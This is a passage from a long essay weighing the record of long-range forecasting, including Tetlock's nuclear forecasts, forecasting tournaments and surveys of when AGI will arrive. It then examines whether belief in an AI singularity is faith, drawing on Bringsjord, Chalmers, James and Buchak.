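Prieto found no clear relation between the accuracy of predictions and how far ahead they looked. This is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't fall with distance, because only 13 per cent of the predictions looked four years or more ahead, and staff may have made long-range predictions only when the answer seemed fairly predictable. Staff also usually scored their own predictions.

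The best evidence over longer periods comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for showing how badly political experts forecast. He once wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". In 1988 and 1997 he had collected some forecasts for 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he could score them. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses them to compare the views of "Radical Skeptics", who think long-range forecasting is futile, with those of "Moderate Meliorists", who expect it to work on some subjects and fail on others.

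The forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chances of 40 possible secessions and border changes. The table gives the Brier scores of the specialists in each subject and of the other forecasters. The last column gives the score a forecaster would have received by assigning every case the average rate at which change actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

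| Subject and horizon | Specialists | Others | Actual average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Error rises partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five, which increases the uncertainty term regardless of skill. Comparing the specialists with the benchmark in the last column allows for this. On nuclear weapons, their error was about two thirds lower than the benchmark at ten years and half lower at 25. On borders, it was about a third lower at ten years and only about an eighth lower at 25. Skill therefore declined with distance on both subjects, but the specialists still showed considerable skill on nuclear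 weapons at 25 years. On average, they gave a 72 per cent chance to countries that became nuclear powers within that period, against 9 per cent for those that did not.

The test was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period. Tetlock and his co-authors also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects on which forecasters had a fair chance of success. They accept that a Skeptic could attribute the result to easy questions in a quiet period of history.

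A single event could easily have reversed part of this result. In 1997 the specialists in nuclear weapons gave a 5 per cent chance that somebody would use one in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13 per cent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but an attack would have left them with a worse Brier score than the others, 0.85 against 0.73.

The study also bears only indirectly on Popper's argument. Engineers had known how to build an atomic bomb since 1945, so the forecasters were predicting who would use existing knowledge, not what anybody would discover. The study shows that forecasting skill can decline over longer horizons even when no new idea is involved, and that it can last 25 years on a subject of this sort.

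The evidence that better methods reduce error is strongest at short range. In a later tournament, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, most questions were about events only one to six months ahead. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the best forecasters benefited from training in probability and from working in teams. At long range, the clearest gain comes from averaging. Tetlock and colleagues found that averaging many people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, probably because random errors cancel out. Averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person, so it can't help if everyone has failed to think of the same invention.

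### A tournament that began in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, held a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved by mid-2025.

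Four of those questions concerned the performance of AI systems. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth question asked when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

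| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Both expected climate technology to progress faster than it did. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50.

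Across all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly.

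The AI results do not fully fit either view of the limits. Language models existed in 2022, and much of the later progress came from making them larger and training them on more data. Some came from newer ideas, such as rewarding a model for long chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer. A follower of Popper could say the forecasters missed what they could not have known. But a test score, like a chess rating, can be predicted from its trend, and some participants must have given high scores a much better chance than the average forecast did.

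The short-range results don't yet show whom to believe about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so people who expect a catastrophe by 2100 and people who don't have about equally good records so far. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Long-Term Forecasting*, an online essay, suggests that long-range tournament forecasts are closer to opinion polls than to predictions, because they depend on too many intermediate events. Tetlock's results on nuclear weapons are a counterexample, though perhaps a favourable one.

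### Dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from the 1950s. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions closely resembled the ones that had already failed.

One would expect this pattern if the predicted dates contained little information. A person who says "in twenty years" every year from 1950 onwards will be right at most once. But the pattern does not prove that every forecaster was guessing. Someone who said "in twenty years" in 2010 may have had better reasons than someone who said it in 1960, and a reader could not tell this from the predicted date alone.

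Surveys reach more people, but their results can depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for the research project AI Impacts (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every *occupation*, and that forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

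An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The two forecast dates should therefore be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. People may picture a list of separate skills when they read about tasks, and a hospital without doctors when they read about occupations. The surveys also asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent, and others for the chance within a fixed number of years, such as 20. The second question produced later dates. From one year's survey to the next, the forecast for tasks came forward by 13 years, a large change but much smaller than the 69-year gap between the dates for tasks and occupations.

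The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's own panel in April and May 2026. To count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a commercially available system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median date for that agreement was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

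The experts' forecast of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Given an 80 per cent chance that it does, the overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). On a straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057.

The Forecasting Research Institute once misdescribed its panel's forecasts in a report. The panel had considered three scenarios, of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and forecast what share of the panel would later choose each one as the closest match. The report treated these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios. But someone who is certain that progress will fall on the border between moderate and rapid may expect half the panel to choose "rapid" without thinking that rapid progress has a 50 per cent chance. The institute revised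 the report after readers pointed this out, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If variation here means variance, then getting all the experts to agree on a typical forecast would reduce the standard deviation only to √½, or about 71 per cent, of its original value. A policymaker who waits for the experts to agree would therefore still face a wide range of dates.

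In early 2025, the median forecast among users of the forecasting site Metaculus was that the "first general AI system" would arrive in about 2031. By July 2026 the median had moved to October 2032, although AI systems had meanwhile reached milestones such as the Olympiad gold earlier than most forecasters expected. The predicted date was about six years away both times, which resembles the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala found.

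The question's requirements could also explain the delay. To qualify on Metaculus, a system must pass written tests and a long conversation with a judge, and it must also control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from its instructions. A forecaster who sees rapid progress in mathematics but slow progress in robotics can reasonably choose a later date. The people who answer the question also change over time, so the median alone does not show which of these caused the delay.

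### Forecasts for the next year or two

Short-range forecasts of AI can be checked soon after they are made. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the best 80% time horizon on METR's measure was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

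The experts had not yet been proved wrong, since their forecast of 3.4 was still above the observed 3.1. But nearly all the progress they expected in eight months had appeared in under three weeks. Their forecast implied log₂(3.4/1.5), or about 1.2 doublings, in a little over eight months. This is one doubling every seven months, the rate in METR's original data. At the faster rate METR had estimated for the period since 2024, they would have predicted about 11 hours. So their forecast looks like an extension of the older trend, whether or not they calculated it that way.

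The experts were more cautious about later progress, with a median date of 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours. If the horizon reached 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts must have expected progress to slow, or given the trend less weight when considering a more impressive result. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was closer to their own short-term trend.

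Other forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research. When the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace. It later put the figure closer to 75 per cent.

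In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, this would take 23/0.65, or about 35 months, until March 2028. At 75 per cent, it would take until November 2027. Both dates assume that the ratio stays the same. If AI speeds up its own development, as the scenario supposes, a small early delay could grow or shrink.

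Missing by a year over three years is much better than the record of most futurists. However, the project graded its own scenario, and the quantities it could measure mostly followed existing trends. The scenario's most important claims concern what happens after AI automates research, and evidence about 2025 hardly tests those. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) gives slightly earlier dates than before and reports somewhat more confidence in them. The dates now depend partly on when an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code, which is a question about the company's choices as well as about test scores.

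### Test scores and social effects

Forecasters may overestimate AI's effects even when they underestimate its abilities. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at their work within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs became very good at finding particular diseases on scans. But radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility, and in 2025 American hospitals were still struggling to hire enough of them.

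The tournament's forecasts for carbon capture failed in a similar way. In 2022, people already knew how to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but the amount they would remove by 2024 depended on costs, subsidies and how quickly firms could build plants. A test score depends on fewer things, because somebody can run the test in a day once a model exists.

There is still very little evidence about how accurate forecasts of AI's wider effects are. In 2025 and 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. AI's faster progress on tests may well have raised their estimates, but nobody will be able to check the accuracy of these forecasts for years.

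Some answers will come sooner, in 2030, when the institute can check its 2022 forecasts of labour force participation in rich countries and of the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. If those forecasts turn out to be as far below the actual figures as the forecasts of test scores were, that would be good evidence that the forecasters underestimated AI as a whole. If they turn out to be accurate, the forecasters will have underestimated mostly how well AI would do on tests.

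### Many questions, few independent cases

The number of marked forecasts exaggerates how much evidence there is. Take the superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI results in 2022. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would have been

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 32,000, and the forecasters would look absurdly mistaken. But the same improvement in language models lay behind all four. If the results always occurred together or not at all, as far as the separate probabilities allow, the chance would have been 2.3 per cent, the lowest of them. The superforecasters made a serious mistake about AI, but it was closer to one mistake than to four.

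Statisticians have a formula for this. If each pair of n results has a correlation ρ, their average carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With n = 4 and ρ = 0.8, this is about 1.2. With all 38 of the tournament's resolved questions, a correlation of only 0.1 would reduce them to about eight. The same applies to Tetlock's nuclear forecasts. Pakistan tested its weapons within weeks of India in 1998, so even the three new nuclear powers are not three independent cases.

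The choice of questions matters as much as their number. Forecasters would score almost perfectly if asked only whether the Sun will rise, and no better than chance if asked to predict coin tosses. Tetlock chose subjects between these extremes. Measuring how predictable technology is in general would require a representative sample of questions about everything that matters in 2050, including inventions that nobody had thought of in 2025. The record leaves out such inventions, although they are the cases that Popper and Kauffman had most in mind.

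The record therefore cannot confirm that error has a lower limit on questions that depend on new ideas. It also does not support the view that better methods will keep lowering the error indefinitely. Training and teamwork have been shown to help mainly on questions a few months ahead, and in the 2022 tournament even the combined judgment of specialists and superforecasters did not beat extending the trend. The record does count against two stronger claims. Forecasts about nuclear weapons still showed skill after 25 years, which is hard to reconcile with the view that all long-range forecasting is futile. Kahn and Wiener's results make it unreasonable to trust a confident list of inventions just because experts wrote it.

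More evidence will come slowly. Testing a method's 25-year forecasts takes 25 years, and by then forecasters will probably be using a different method. Tetlock's forecasters of 1997 also estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within a century. The specialists said 40 per cent and the others said 42. Nobody can score those estimates until 2097 unless a weapon is used before then.

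## Whether belief in a singularity is faith, and whether faith can justify action

Nobody will be able to check most forecasts of a singularity for decades, and some critics think that people who are confident of one before then are relying on faith. In 2012 Selmer Bringsjord, who directs an AI and reasoning laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and his coauthors Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello called believers in the singularity *fideists*, people who believe something on faith, without sufficient argument or evidence.

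They thought that believers in the singularity are fideists whether or not it happens, just as a man who is sure he will win the lottery has no good reason for his belief even if he wins. They did not claim that the singularity won't happen.

### Weighty, unseen and distant in time

The three authors took their framework from the philosophy of religion, where philosophers have long asked what could justify belief in miracles. A miracle such as the Resurrection is weighty, because a great deal follows if it happened. It is also unseen by anyone now alive, and distant in time. The singularity is also weighty, unseen and distant, but it lies in the future rather than the past.

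*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, an outline Bringsjord and Bringsjord published in 2011, describes three views about when a person should believe in something like the singularity. Rationalists require a deductive argument. The strictest want a proof, while moderates accept an argument whose conclusion is evident. Empiricists require direct perception of the thing. Fideists think people ought to believe without evidence, or even because the evidence is against the belief. The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard is the usual example. Bringsjord and Bringsjord point out that even religious thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz regarded fideism as wishful thinking, and they doubt that anyone should take it seriously in science and engineering.

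Nobody has perceived a machine far more intelligent than people, so belief in the singularity fails the empiricist test. To show that this belief also fails the rationalist test, the 2012 chapter examines the best-known argument for the singularity.

### From human-level AI to something far beyond it

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in steps. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. In paraphrase, the argument runs:

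1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every step of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

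Chalmers gave two main reasons for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people will probably learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He admitted that every route to AI had proved surprisingly hard, and that the failure of earlier predictions should lower confidence. His credence in human-level AI before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half", and he said he would be surprised to see it by about 2040.

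The second premise depends on how people create AI. Parents already create human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't improve that method enough to reliably produce geniuses. Chalmers expected that AI would either come from a method engineers can improve, such as a learning algorithm, or help them find such a method.

The third premise is Good's argument that a machine better than people at designing machines will design a better one still. Chalmers identified its crucial assumption, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and that AI++ means 100 times human intelligence. Starting from the human level, 49 generations are enough to reach AI++, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. But if the gain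 halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting level.

### An objection to certainty

Bringsjord and his co-authors focused on the first premise, asking readers to suppose that the human mind can do things no ordinary computer can. Their example was the infinite-time Turing machine, an imaginary computer that can complete infinitely many steps and then carry on. It could determine whether any ordinary program ever stops by running the program forever and then checking the result. Suppose also that AI consists of ordinary computing and is created by ordinary computing alone. Then AI will never reach the human level. Bringsjord and his co-authors claimed only that these suppositions are consistent, not that they are true. Their consistency is enough to show that the first premise is not certain.

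This is correct, but Chalmers never said that the premise was certain. The same method would also count against forecasts that everybody accepts. An unnoticed black hole could, without contradiction, pass close to the Earth next year, so next year's eclipses are not certain either, but nobody says that astronomers predict them on faith. An argument can make its conclusion probable even if none of its premises is certain. If the first premise has a probability of 0.8, and each of the two later steps has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.8³, or about 0.51.

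Chalmers had also answered earlier versions of the objection. His argument does not require AI to be an ordinary computer, so if the brain relies on a physical process that computers cannot reproduce, engineers might build a device that uses the same process. He thought the objection was harder to dismiss if a non-physical mind affects the brain, because engineers might then have nothing to copy, but he saw little evidence that such a mind exists.

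In one of two replies printed with the chapter, the futurist Michael Anissimov asked what basis anyone has for thinking that people surpass ordinary computers. He suspected that this view came from an intuition that humans are special, like the one that once led people to think of themselves as separate from the animals. His reply is partly beside the point, because the objection requires only that people might surpass computers. However, a possibility with no evidence behind it should lower a credence very little.

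The underlying question of whether, and how far, thinking is computable is still open. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) treats AI as the study of that question. Rapaport wrote it as the "Yes" side of a planned debate book in which Bringsjord was to argue "No".

### Vinge's reply

In the other reply, Vinge wrote that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that scientists do better to combine reasoning with experiments that disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible. Since people can rarely run such experiments on future technology, he recommended considering several scenarios, working out what signs would indicate each, and watching for those signs.

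His reply exposes a gap in the framework. Nobody can perceive a future event, so the empiricist test as Bringsjord and his co-authors state it rules out belief in next year's harvest as well as in the singularity. A farmer also cannot deduce the harvest from premises he is certain of. He plants wheat because it has usually grown before. People base almost everything they believe about the future on this kind of evidence, and doing so is not faith.

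A commenter on *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, an online forum thread, made a simpler objection. Bringsjord and his co-authors try to debunk believers' arguments, but someone who believes something because of an argument is not a fideist, even if the argument is bad. She has made a mistake and may change her mind when somebody points it out.

Some people probably do hold the belief on faith, and one can test for this by asking what would change their minds. Let S be the claim that there will be a singularity by 2060, and E some sign of it, such as AI doing most of a laboratory's research unaided by 2030. The rules of probability require that

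P(S) = P(E) × P(S given E) + P(not E) × P(S given not E).

Suppose a woman's credence in S is 0.6 and she thinks she has an even chance of seeing a sign, E. If seeing E would raise her credence to 0.75, then not seeing it must lower her credence to 0.45, since the two figures have to average 0.6. Someone who would become more confident if the sign appeared, but no less confident if it didn't, is not responding to evidence.

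### Programs that write programs

Bringsjord and his co-authors suggested their own sign, which was whether a machine could write a program to compute a simple function given in standard mathematical notation. Vinge thought computers in 2012 could already do this about as well as people. AI systems in 2026 do it in seconds, and they write much longer programs from descriptions in plain English.

In October 2024 Google's chief executive said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

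These are the companies' own figures. They also measure how much code AI writes, not how much faster the work goes. Suppose an engineer spends 30 per cent of her time writing code and the rest deciding what to build and checking that it works. If AI does 80 per cent of the coding without taking up any of her time, she saves 24 per cent of her time and works about 1.3 times as fast (1/0.76).

AI-written code still matters more to Chalmers's argument than, say, skill at chess. Because some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, he gave a version of the argument that doesn't assume it is. This version requires an ability that amplifies itself, meaning systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it, and his example was programming. The argument also requires a link between that ability and whatever people care about. He thought a link with scientific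 ability was more plausible than one with the capacity for happiness.

The companies' figures are good evidence that machines can program, but they do not show that programming ability amplifies itself. METR's study of Anthropic is more direct evidence on that question, because METR attributed most of a measured speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

In 2011 Bringsjord and Bringsjord also thought that facts anyone could observe counted against the singularity, for example that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to hold a conversation. Machines now converse fluently for hours. If the toddler's superiority was evidence against the singularity, the loss of that superiority must be some evidence for it.

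Bringsjord could answer that such systems are not what he meant by intelligence. In a 2022 Mind Matters podcast interview, *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, he distinguished shallow AI from real AI and discussed his Lovelace test, which is meant to detect creativity. The distinction may be sound, but critics of the singularity also have to say in advance what would change their minds. Vinge had complained that people call milestones trivial only after machines reach them.

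The charge of fideism was too broad in 2012 and is harder to defend now. It still applies to people who are certain that a singularity will happen, since the evidence for the later steps of Chalmers's argument remains thin, but not to those who give it a moderate probability because of what machines can already do.

### The shape of an apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has studied how closely some predictions about AI resemble religious ones. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, trace the resemblance mainly to the roboticist Hans Moravec and to Kurzweil, who both expected computers to surpass people and people to merge with machines, after which intelligence would spread through the universe.

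Geraci sees in this story the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, such as the Book of Revelation. The story divides the world in two, in this case into mind and body. The people who tell it feel alienated because biological minds learn slowly and bodies die. They look forward to a glorious new world, which they expect to enter in a transformed state by copying their minds into machines. Geraci also sees a parallel in the order of events. In some Christian accounts, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the world ends, and in the technological version, machines create a paradise on Earth before they replace biological life.

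Geraci goes further in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* and says that these beliefs come from religious beliefs that pervade Western culture. He points out that other approaches to robots and AI are common in Japan. Singler, an anthropologist, found that religious stories and themes return even in openly atheist communities that aim to perfect human rationality.

The singularity's resemblance to an apocalyptic story is good evidence about why the idea appeals to people, but it does not show whether the idea is true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the theory partly because it resembled the biblical creation. Most accepted it after radio astronomers announced in 1965 that they had detected radiation left over from the hot early universe. Nuclear war would also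 fit an apocalyptic story, but it is a real possibility because the warheads exist.

One precursor of these ideas was Nikolai Fedorov, a 19th-century Russian Orthodox thinker who wanted to use science to raise the dead. A commenter on *[LINK] Charlie Stross* argued that this background is relevant only if today's enthusiasts share some of his false beliefs. By the same reasoning, Geraci's comparison counts more against some claims than others. The hope of living forever inside a machine is close to the religious hope and needs separate evidence, but Chalmers's conclusion about AI++ does not require copying a mind.

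Geraci's work also weakens one common reason for believing in a singularity, which is that many other people believe in it. If people in Western countries would find the story attractive whether or not it was true, their belief is hardly evidence for it. This does not affect the evidence from computing trends and test results.

### William James and decisions that can't wait

Bringsjord and his co-authors assumed that faith has no place in engineering. Vinge disagreed. He wrote that if entrepreneurs had less faith, there would be fewer failures, but the world would also lose or postpone many wonderful innovations. Bringsjord and his co-authors had set aside the idea that high stakes can justify faith, as in Pascal's wager, but faith might be rational in other ways.

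In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the psychologist and philosopher William James defended a right to believe without sufficient evidence. He argued that a person's feelings may decide between two hypotheses when the evidence cannot, provided that the choice, which he called an option, is live, forced and momentous. An option is *live* if both hypotheses seem possible to her, and *forced* if she cannot avoid choosing. It is *momentous* if the chance is unique, the stakes are high or the choice is irreversible. His example of a momentous option was an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole.

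Belief in the singularity is usually not a forced option, because a person can give it a credence of 0.3 instead of accepting or rejecting it. Decisions about it often are forced, because a government that puts off deciding whether to prepare has in effect chosen not to prepare for now. James's conditions therefore do more to justify acting before the evidence is complete than to justify believing.

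### Faith as a decision to stop looking

In *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2012) gives an account of faith based on action. She denies that having faith means being more confident than the evidence warrants, or acting as if one were certain. If it meant acting as if certain, a person with faith in God would have to risk a million dollars on a bet that wins a penny if God exists.

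On Buchak's account, a person has faith in a claim if she takes a risk on it and would rather commit now than look for more evidence first. In her example, Ann and Erin are both 90 per cent sure that Dan can keep a secret. Ann tells him her secret. Erin first asks a third person about him, hears that he is reliable, and then tells him hers. Both women start with the same credence and end up telling Dan, but only Ann shows faith in him.

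Faith in this sense does not require people to distort their beliefs. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in *Lara Buchak replies* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013), Buchak wrote that one "shouldn't manufacture high credences when the evidence doesn't yield them". She still has to explain why a rational person would ever prefer not to look for more evidence.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected value never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before deciding. Looking generally helps if the evidence could change the decision, and otherwise makes no difference.

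Good's result does not apply when looking for more evidence has a downside. The friend may be free to listen only today, or an injured patient may die while the driver checks the van. Buchak concludes that when the harm from delay outweighs the value of the evidence, even someone who maximises expected value should commit herself.

### When looking first scores worse

Buchak also thinks that a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes. If a gamble pays H with probability p and a smaller amount L otherwise, its expected value is L + p(H − L). In Buchak's theory, its value is

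L + r(p) × (H − L)

where r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Is it Rational to Have Faith?* (2019), a lecture handout on her theory, uses r(p) = p². The chance of doing better than the worst outcome then counts for less than its probability.

Suppose that an action pays 10 if some belief is true and 0 if it is false, while a safe option pays 5 either way. A cautious woman, for whom r(p) = p², has a credence of 0.8 in the belief. If she commits herself to acting, the value is

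0.8² × 10 = 6.4

which is better than 5. She could instead look at some free evidence first. It has an equal chance of moving her credence up to 0.95 or down to 0.65. At 0.95 she would act, since 0.95² × 10 is about 9. At 0.65 she would choose the safe option, since 0.65² × 10 is only about 4.2.

If she plans to look first, she has a 0.475 chance of getting 10, a 0.5 chance of 5 and a 0.025 chance of 0. She is therefore sure of at least 0, has a 0.975 chance of getting at least 5, and has a 0.475 chance of getting the second 5. The value of looking first is

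0.975² × 5 + 0.475² × 5 ≈ 5.9.

Committing herself without looking scores higher under this rule, so she should refuse to look at the evidence even though it is free. Bad news would probably mislead her, because if her credence fell to 0.65 she would choose the safe option, although the belief would still be more likely to be true than false.

Someone who maximises expected value loses nothing by looking at further evidence before she acts. Committing herself to act without looking is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8. If she looks and gets bad news, acting is still worth 6.5 to her, more than the 5 she would get by not acting, so she acts whatever she learns. Looking first is therefore also worth 8.

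The result depends on how strong the evidence can be. Suppose the evidence has a 0.75 chance of raising the credence to 0.95 and a 0.25 chance of lowering it to 0.35. For the cautious woman, looking first is now worth about 7.2, compared with 6.4 for committing without looking. Buchak accepts this, holding that faith is rational only if the person already has a high credence and no available evidence would count decisively against the belief.

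With this stronger evidence, the expected-value maximiser also does better by looking. Its value to her is 8.375, against 8 for committing herself. But suppose that the delay takes an amount c off the payoff of 10. She pays this only if she eventually acts and the belief is true, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.95, or 0.7125. Looking is then worth

8.375 − 0.7125c

and falls below 8 once c is greater than about 0.53. A delay that costs little more than 5 per cent of the prize is enough to make commitment the better choice.

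The argument from costly delay is easier to accept than the argument from caution. In the first example, the cautious woman would give up as much as half a point of value to avoid seeing free evidence. Many decision theorists would take that as a reason to reject the rule. Even if the rule is reasonable for a person who bears the risk alone, it is a weak justification for an official whose decision affects other people, since they may want him to look at the evidence.

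### Faith in a long project

In *Faith and Steadfastness in the Face of Counter-Evidence*, Buchak (2017) adds that faith lets people finish long and risky projects they might otherwise abandon, because a person with faith keeps to her commitment when some evidence goes against it. Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks for decades while most AI researchers thought the approach had little future, and neural networks became the basis of today's AI systems.

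The computer scientist Douglas Lenat was as steadfast as Hinton but less successful. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by writing down millions of everyday facts and rules by hand. He worked on it until he died in 2023, and it never came close to human-level intelligence. Faith helped sustain work on both ideas long enough for people to find out how well they worked, though it did not make Hinton's idea better than Lenat's. Such faith can benefit a field of research if different people have faith in different approaches.

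That supports faith among researchers and investors who risk their own time and money. It gives much less support to a government that stakes a country's future on one forecast, because nobody is trying the alternative. Buchak's conditions are also hard to meet for a singularity, because new evidence about AI arrives every few months and some of it could greatly change a reasonable person's credence. Committing for twenty years on the evidence of 2026 would therefore be justified only if delay would do great harm.

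### Helping to bring about the inevitable

Popper knew from experience how believing that a future is inevitable can affect what people do. In an interview that vmasrani quotes in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, he explained why he had been a communist in his youth. Marxists claimed to know from the laws of history that socialism had to come. People would die in the struggle, and more would die if anyone resisted, so everyone seemed to have a duty to help, especially those who, like Popper, hated violence. He summed up the rule as "Help to bring about the inevitable!" and called the reasoning a trap.

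The trap depends on the certainty that socialism will come, since only then is resistance sure to do nothing but add to the deaths. If socialism might not come, resistance might prevent it, and the deaths its supporters cause may achieve nothing. Quillette's *The Open Society and Its New Enemies* (2025) describes how political leaders who see themselves as "facilitators of an inescapable future" can excuse any amount of present suffering by pointing to the world to come.

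vmasrani thinks that people who expect superintelligence have fallen into the same trap, and that they neglect disease, poverty and war as a result. In a similar complaint, the blog post *Future of AI 5* points out that while people worried about a day of judgment, the AI company DeepMind obtained the medical records of 1.6 million patients without anyone consulting them.

Attention is limited, so this is a fair concern. But the comparison with Marxism fits some people much better than others. Many people who worry about superintelligence hope to prevent a disaster, which would be pointless if they thought it was inevitable. The comparison fits better when an AI company argues that it should build superintelligence first because somebody will build it anyway. If every company reasons this way, each gives the others a reason to hurry, which makes the prediction more likely to come true.

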